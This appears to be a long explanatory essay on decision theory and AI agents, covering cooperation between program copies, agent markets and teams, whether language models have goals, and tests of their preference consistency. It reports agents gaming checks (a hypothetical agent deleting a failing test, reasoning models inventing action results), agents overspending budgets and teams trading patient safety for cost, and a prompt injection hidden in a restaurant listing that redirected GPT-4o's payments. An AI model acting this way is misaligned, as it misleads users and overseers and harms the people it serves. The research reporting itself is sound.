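Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are copies of one program with the same input, and there is no mediator. Whether they should cooperate depends on how one interprets "given the action" in the formula for expected utility.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. A player's move has no effect on its copy's move, so the probability *p* that the copy cooperates is the same whatever the player does:

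EU(cooperate) = 4p

EU(defect) = 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is.

Evidential decision theory also counts what the action indicates. If a player cooperates, its copy has probably cooperated as well. Let *q* be the probability that the two moves match:

EU(cooperate) = 4q

EU(defect) = 1q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 5q

Cooperating is better if q is above two thirds. For perfect copies, it is worth 4 and defecting is worth 1.

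Causal theorists reply that the copy's move is already settled, and that defecting gains more whichever move it is. They add that evidential reasoning can lead people to avoid harmless actions because those actions are signs of something bad. If a gene caused both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself were safe, quitting would protect nobody, but it seems that people who reasoned evidentially would still quit. Evidential theorists respond that copies that reason evidentially get 4 each, while copies that reason causally get 1 each.

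The program's designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. The designer's choice causes both copies' moves, so if the copies will meet only each other, causal reasoning also favours building them to cooperate. The two theories still disagree about what a copy should do once it is running. For language models, the value of q is uncertain because two copies draw their tokens separately and often have different prompts.

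Making the same choice is a disadvantage when agents need to spread out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching while the others stayed. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road.

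Copies of an agent can coordinate better when each is given something that distinguishes it from the others. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent saw a different number, and dropped from 6.00 to 5.12 when all nine saw the same number. The overall share of agents making the most popular request was almost the same whether the numbers were shared or different, so the improvement came from how those requests were spread across groups. Gemini also improved with different numbers. Haiku agents all made the same choice in every condition.

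### Programs that read each other

Agents can also cooperate because they have read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium in 2004. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it as a set of programs from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

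The simplest cooperative example is IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs above, two IsMeBots get 4 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Causal reasoning also supports this choice, because here changing the program changes the opponent's move. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the two defect against each other.

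FairBot avoids this by looking at what the other program does. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why they aren't:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
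2. FairBot's code shows that if P has a proof, P is true. This conditional statement can itself be proved.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P" can also prove P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot doesn't cooperate with a program that always defects, because no sound proof could show that the program cooperates. So no program can exploit FairBot. Extra comments in a program's code also don't matter.

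A program can also use simulation instead of a proof. One such program cooperates 5% of the time without simulating anything, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. When it plays against a copy of itself, the simulations nest, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain with cooperation. The chain therefore always ends, after 20 levels on average, and both programs cooperate.

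Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game remains, so two programs that ignore each other's code and always defect are still in equilibrium. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing other programs was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. It also cites a 2026 benchmark in which language models that reasoned better were more likely to defect in games played only once.

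A language model is much harder to analyse than FairBot. An opponent could read the model's prompt or simulate the model, but either might reveal the highest price the owner would pay, along with the model's intention to cooperate.

### Markets of agents

Economists, including Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to make searching and negotiating much cheaper. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well this works in a simulated market where agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for up to 300 businesses. An order had value to a customer only if it met every requirement, such as a certain dish and live music. The researchers subtracted the price paid from that value.

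When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain close to the maximum possible. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Customers' total gain also fell when the first list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

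They also tended to accept the first offer. Across the models tested, the first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third often never won. Bansal and colleagues compare this to satisficing, but Simon's satisficer at least sets a target, whereas these agents often paid before they could know whether a better offer was coming. A business in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its prices. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Fake instructions hidden in a restaurant's description often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to that restaurant, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. All these models are now more than a year old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

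Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, found that people's deals differed even when they used the same model. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide, and neither gained anything if they failed to agree. Everyone earned a bonus for getting a larger share, so they all had the same goal.

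In this experiment, copies of a model behaved more like their different owners than like one standard economic agent. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly. Personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained 63%. Better models made little difference. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), gender and personality helped to predict outcomes, although the agents had no information about either.

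Model quality mattered more in other experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Agents running the stronger Opus model earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase than those running Haiku, according to Practical Ecommerce. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents. Agents can also fail their owners without facing a stronger opponent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes buyers' agents that exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price.

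### Teams of agents

Agents that share a resource have to coordinate even when nobody is bargaining. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. They used 77 scenarios and five models. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers' agents shared a queue for merging code before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. These are the scores, as percentages of the best possible result, for teams whose agents could send each other messages:

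| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the computing-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic scenarios with scattered facts, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed, so missing information was often not the problem.

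A fourth setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user made a special request. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 orders succeed, against 46% when the researchers only ran them again. Allowing only a lead agent to pay made 47% succeed, barely more than rerunning them. But a lead agent that set priorities improved results for the computing budget, and in the clinic three added instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The remedy therefore depends on what went wrong, and a single coordinator is not always available, since users with competing interests may not want to share one.

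A team of agents can do worse than a single agent even when its members have no competing interests. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

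Teams of agents gave up more safety to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two other models. But capability did not predict the gap in general. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

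Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer had its own instructions and record of the work, and tended to stay within its assigned part. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The gap fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. A language model labelled these behaviours after being told how each run ended, which might have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

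Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to name one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to the level of a single agent.

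## Whether language models have goals

The agents in the marketplace and team experiments all had tasks, such as ordering a meal or catching cases of sepsis. Researchers disagree about whether the language models that run such agents have goals. If they don't, it is unclear how a definition of intelligence as skill in reaching goals applies to the best-known AI systems of the 2020s.

### Sutton's argument

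Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, thinks that language models have no goals. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and he cited McCarthy's definition in support. He said that something without a goal is just "a behaving system". Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." The model's predictions don't change the text it is predicting.

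Sutton also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say. A chess program can learn whether a move was good because the game ends in a win or a loss. A model trained only on text has examples of what people wrote in various situations, but no results showing whether writing it was a good idea. It also doesn't learn from a user's unexpected reply once in use, because the reply doesn't change its weights.

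This is a fair description of pretraining. In the bus garage, replacing an engine changed the next period's wear, so the manager had to plan ahead. In pretraining, a model's guess affects its score for one token but not which token comes next, because the text has already been written. Someone trying to predict a conversation could steer it towards predictable topics, but pretraining gives a model no opportunity to do this and no reason to learn how.

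Requiring a system to change the world seems too strict a test for having a goal. A weather forecaster who wants to be accurate has a goal, even though forecasts don't change the weather. We call it a goal partly because the forecaster would act on it, for example by buying a better barometer. A pretrained model's low loss doesn't show that it would do anything comparable.

In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says the ordinary view is that a mind needs a goal, and that AI researchers have only recently departed from this view.

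### Patel's replies

Patel pointed out that a model can predict a user's reply when asked, and that it can abandon an approach to a mathematics problem when the approach is failing. Sutton replied that answering a question about the future is different from being surprised by what happens and learning from the surprise.

Patel's best example was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where language models had reached the gold-medal standard. He argued that such a model seems to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was more like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

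In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later argued that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token. This doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the prediction still has no effect on what comes next. Patel's stronger argument is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and a program that typed random characters would practically never produce a working application. Imitating people makes a model competent enough to succeed occasionally, and developers can then train it on results. Patel accepts that models' inability to keep learning on the job is a serious gap, but this is separate from whether they have goals.

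Sutton and Patel were discussing the model's own goals. McCarthy's wording refers to the ability to achieve goals in the world, and those goals could be someone else's. A solicitor, for example, needs intelligence to carry out a client's wishes but doesn't have to share them. On this reading, a model that completes many kinds of task for its users is intelligent to some degree even if it has no goals of its own.

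### Training for results

Sutton's concession about proofs also applies to programming. To train a model to program, developers let it write and run code, and reward it if the finished program passes a set of tests. The code it writes determines its next input, such as an error message, and training strengthens whole sequences of actions that end in a pass.

Suppose a model learned from programmers of whom 30% handled leap years correctly and 70% made the same mistake. The model predicts their code best by copying those proportions, which gives an average loss of 0.61 on this choice. A model that wrote the correct version 99% of the time would predict much worse, with a loss of 3.23. But if the reward is 1 for passing a test that includes a leap year and 0 for failing, the first model averages 0.30 and the second 0.99. Training on results therefore makes a model more likely to write code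 that works, even where most programmers get it wrong.

By 2026, agents trained in this way often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent may detect that one change has broken something else, repair it, and test the program again. The steps differ from run to run but tend to end in a working program, and people would ordinarily call that pursuing a goal. The agent also has to discover some consequences of its actions by trial and error, since it may not be able to predict what badly documented software will do.

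As Sutton would point out, the agent's weights don't change while it works. That limits what it can learn, but it doesn't rule out having goals, since a person who couldn't form new memories could still want a cup of tea.

### Three meanings of a model's goal

Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" for different things:

- The training objective is the quantity that developers adjusted the model to improve, such as accurate prediction, raters' approval or tests passed.
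- The assigned task is what the user or developer asks for in the prompt.
- The behavioural tendency is whatever the model's actions reliably bring about across many situations, whether or not anyone asked for it.

Suppose developers rewarded an agent for passing tests, and a user asks it to fix a payroll program. Fixing the program would meet both the training objective and the user's request. Deleting the failing test might meet the training objective, but it wouldn't fix the program. To establish what the agent tends to do, someone would also have to see how it acts when it can't delete the test, when nobody will run the tests, or when the user asks it to leave a known bug alone.

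Sutton's argument is about the training objective in pretraining. It applies little to assigned tasks, which a model can carry out regardless of how it acquired the ability. Experiments are needed to establish whether a model has a particular tendency, and it can have one without having consistent preferences overall.

Governments have faced the same ambiguity in defining AI. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In 2023 it replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". It also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video.

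The OECD explains that objectives are explicit if a developer programs them directly. They can also be implicit in rules that people specify, or the system may learn them. A self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules has the implicit objective of protecting lives, though it doesn't "know" this. In the OECD's account, ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through preference training, rather than through explicit programming. Sutton would deny that imitation can supply an objective. The new wording lets regulators apply a rule to a chatbot without first settling that question.

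### Characters with goals

Another view is that the goals belong to characters that a model plays. The pseudonymous writer janus compares a model trained on text to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person who wants to cross a river and a rock that rolls into it, but the laws themselves have no goals. Similarly, a model can write a scene in which a burglar tries to escape and a detective tries to catch him. It produces both characters, so neither character's goal is a good description of what the model is trying to do.

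Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, also describes chatbots as playing roles, and uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot writes that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and finally names the object. If the player regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, the start of a conversation is compatible with many characters, and each further sentence rules some out.

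A character's goals can cause harm even though they are fictional. If a model plays a fraudster and has access to an email account, the emails it sends are real. The view that a model's goals belong to the characters it plays fits a pretrained model better than an agent of 2026. Later training makes the model play one character, a helpful assistant, in most conversations. It also rewards results whether or not they suit any character in the pretraining text. For example, a model that handles leap years correctly 99% of the time no longer resembles the programmers it learned from.

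### Changing what actions do

A formal test for agency can avoid the question of what a system is like inside. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

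Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. The test then works like this:

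1. Change one feature of the world and leave the rest alone. For example, make the ice reverse the mouse's direction 75% of the time. Going left now has the 70% chance.
2. Let the mouse learn about the change through repeated trials, and see whether it switches to going left. If it does, its policy depends on how slippery the ice is.
3. Make the chance of finding cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If it now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
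4. Make the mouse's choice have no effect on where it goes. If it then stops responding to changes in where the cheese is, it had been responding because of what its choice could achieve.

A mouse that passes is an agent whose goal is cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a full version of this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always make the best choice, which language models don't, and that the experimenter can change every relevant part of the world and make the agent aware of each change.

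Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would operate as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is.

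A language model is harder to classify because its weights are frozen too, but it can read about a change. If an agent has been restarting a server with a certain command, reads that the command now erases the disk, and stops using it, the agent has adapted without retraining. If it has no evidence of the change, it will carry on as before, like the thermostat.

The test can also reveal an influence that designers thought they had excluded. In 2021 Tom Everitt, who also helped develop the test, and colleagues proposed a recommender system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of a user's original opinions. They reasoned that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But developers would probably build the user model from past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations alter people's opinions. If people responded to recommendations differently, the predicted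 clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a system may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is, instead of giving a yes or no. A system is goal-directed to the extent that a utility function helps predict what it does. For example, a mouse that can see which of two squares has the cheese, and goes there 80% of the time, is somewhat goal-directed, because a utility function that values cheese helps predict where it goes.

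1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. The result is the logit formula again, with each move's probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the utility of the move and β measures how strongly utility guides the mouse.
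3. Find the β that best predicts the mouse's actual moves. Here it is ln 2, which gives an 80% chance of going to the cheese.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this model gives to the actual moves, and subtract the figure for a coin toss.

The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative and perfect avoidance is just as predictable. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves to compensate. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect.

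If an agent's utility function is unknown, a computer can search for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the goal-directedness score for the official reward fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the official one.

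Shah's twitching robot shows the danger in such a search. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any fixed behaviour gets a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other things, such as where the agent ends up. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little for the same reason. An investigator has to choose an effect of the text instead, such as whether a program runs or a customer renews a subscription. A model pursuing an effect the investigator didn't think to measure could get a misleadingly low score.

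Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their examples are odd cases, such as a mouse looking for cheese when there is none. Every path is then equally good, so the mouse can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. A score of zero seems reasonable there, as long as it means "no evidence of a goal" and not "no goal".

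Their point about detail is more serious, because a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its run fits all three. They also show that when two mice watch each other, the calculations quickly become unmanageable, because each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do. Language-model agents that bargain with each other present the same problem. But a measure can depend on a choice of variables and still be useful. Two investigators who agree to ask about cheese will get the same score, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

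### Tests on language models

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

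In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's skills would allow 17 cm, and it manages 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over the random average, so its score is 0.75. To estimate the height the model's skills would allow, the researchers gave it the simpler job of measuring one block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 towers built with errors of that size.

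They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others, which involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. That could have been sensible, since choosing the tallest blocks doesn't require exact heights, but most of the models then chose badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

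Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

The formula covers only the assigned task. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore reflect competing goals rather than weak ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the results of their actions. The scores are therefore poor evidence about the agents of 2026, though the method would still work on those agents.

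Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate simulated mazes to a goal square. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a fixed pattern such as going right.

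When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training had given the model a tendency that competed with its assigned task.

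The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct its picture of the maze. The reconstructed maps were right about roughly 70% of the squares and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the reconstructed map were accurate, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate picture of the maze. Some of this agreement must be chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. There is also little evidence yet that the model used this map, because altering its internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

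Models behave differently again when nobody assigns them a task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in an experiment designed for people. The people explored gradually, and different people explored in different ways. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model differed little. Each model had its own pattern, so the choices do reflect some tendency. It is unknown whether this tendency would also appear in practical work, but a company that let copies of one model decide what to work on might get much less variety than from the same number of employees.

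## Tests of whether language models choose consistently

A model can reliably head for a goal square in a maze but lack consistent preferences among other outcomes it could affect. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such preferences with methods that economists developed to study people. They ask models to rank outcomes, choose between gambles and put prices on goods, then check whether one utility function could produce all the answers. Other experiments test whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly, and whether it makes the same mistakes each time it attempts a task.

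### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, A or B. They usually asked each question ten times, and always in both orders. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and on outcomes they had compared least often.

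They then fitted a random utility model. It resembles the logit model, but its noise follows a normal distribution and can be larger for some outcomes than for others. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies between occasions, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x's average utility is 1 higher and both outcomes have a σ of 1, the language model should choose x 76% of the time. With a σ of 2 for both, the figure is 64%.

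If a model's choices follow a single utility function, the fitted numbers should also predict answers left out of the fitting. As models became more capable, these predictions became more accurate and circular preferences became rarer. A model that answered at random would form a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

That is good evidence of an orderly ranking, but a simple rule could produce one too. If a program always chose the description that came first alphabetically, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them perfectly. The more capable models also had similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A model could have learned from that data that people dread asteroid impacts, and answer accordingly, without wanting anything itself.

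Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers had models compare different numbers of lives from different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They report that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

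The exchange rates are less reliable than the rankings because they depend heavily on *a*, which measures how much the number of lives affects the answers. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by 1.15, the exchange rate between them is e^(1.15/a), which is about 3 if *a* is 1, 10 if *a* is 0.5, and 100 if *a* is 0.25. When the number of lives has little effect on a model's answers, the model can therefore seem to value some lives a hundred times as much as others, even if its answers differ only modestly between countries.

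### Changes of wording and position

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing the wording or presentation of the questions would alter such results in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, replaced A and B with other labels, and put the questions after long extracts of programming work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. The alphabetical program would fail this test, since translation would reorder its list.

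However, a strong correlation shows only that the overall ranking stays similar when the wording changes. Two outcomes with similar utilities can still swap places. The check also covered only two models, both from OpenAI.

The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to choose A whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the model has to pick something. They averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that utilities then fitted the choices much better. The interpretation is plausible, but averaging removes one kind of inconsistency before the test for consistency, and a user who asks a question only once still gets an answer that includes the order bias.

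An even split could also mean a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley's test, which slightly improves one option, could distinguish a gap from indifference, but Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness only by how decisive the answers were.

Buchanan and Foster tested the effects of position and of extra options on twelve models in June 2026. The models chose between investments with stated expected returns and standard deviations, and answered with one token, without reasoning first. These are some of the scores, where 1 is perfect:

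| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

To test transitivity, the researchers took cases in which a model preferred investment *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and counted how often it also preferred *a* to *c*. They again averaged over both orders. Random answers would score 0.5. Eleven models scored at least 0.957, but Claude 4.5 Haiku violated transitivity in about one case in seven.

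The second test offered the same investment twice, under the labels A and B. A model scores 1 if it gives both labels the same probability, and 0 if it always chooses the same label. Llama's 0.836 corresponds to a split of 58 to 42, and Haiku's 0.072 to about 96 to 4. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the investments are identical. It can matter when they are similar but not identical, because position may then decide which one the customer gets.

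In the third test, they added an investment with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. Nobody should want it, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.5 means those odds tripled or fell to a third, and Gemma's score of 0.122 means they changed fifteenfold. Sampling error somewhat lowers the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, because the researchers had to estimate their probabilities from repeated answers. Buchanan and Foster write that models with a strong position bias also did worst on this test. Gemma fits that pattern, but Gemini does not, and the correlation between the two scores across all twelve models is only about 0.24, so the two weaknesses may have different causes.

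### Prices on someone else's behalf

Asking for dollar values tests consistency more strictly than asking for a ranking, because the amounts can contradict each other even when the ranking is consistent. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay $40 more for flight B than for flight A, and $30 more for C than for B. It should then estimate that C is worth $70 more than A. An estimate of $20 would preserve the ranking, but no set of dollar values for the three flights would match all three estimates.

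Ford and colleagues ran such tests on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described three customers for each of three kinds of product and asked each question 15 times, for 4,500 answers per model. Five models contradicted themselves in all nine combinations of customer and product, while Qwen 3.6 27B did so in only four. But Qwen's answers about hotel rooms were the furthest of all from fitting any utility function, so it probably passed more tests because its answers were noisier, which makes contradictions harder to detect.

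For flights and apartments, the contradictions were fairly small. The best-fitting values missed a model's average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price. For hotel rooms they missed by 19% to 45%, though the hotel questions had a different structure, so the comparison between products is rough. In one to six of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, one offer came out ahead when the model was asked for two separate prices, but the other came out clearly ahead when it was asked for the difference between those prices. In those cases, a shopping agent's choice could depend on which question its programmer used.

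The researchers used one wording for each type of question and assumed that a dollar matters equally at every price. They also had no human answers for comparison. People contradict themselves when they price things, so the results don't show that a model is a worse judge than a human assistant. The results also don't directly conflict with the orderly rankings in *Utility Engineering*, because these models were estimating another person's tastes.

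### Choices under risk

Expected utility theory also requires a gamble's utility to equal the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues had models rank gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, alongside guaranteed outcomes. The more capable the model, the closer a gamble's fitted utility came to that average. This also held when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should be worth the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by the model's estimates of their chances.

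Agents that follow the theory can still have different attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster described each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

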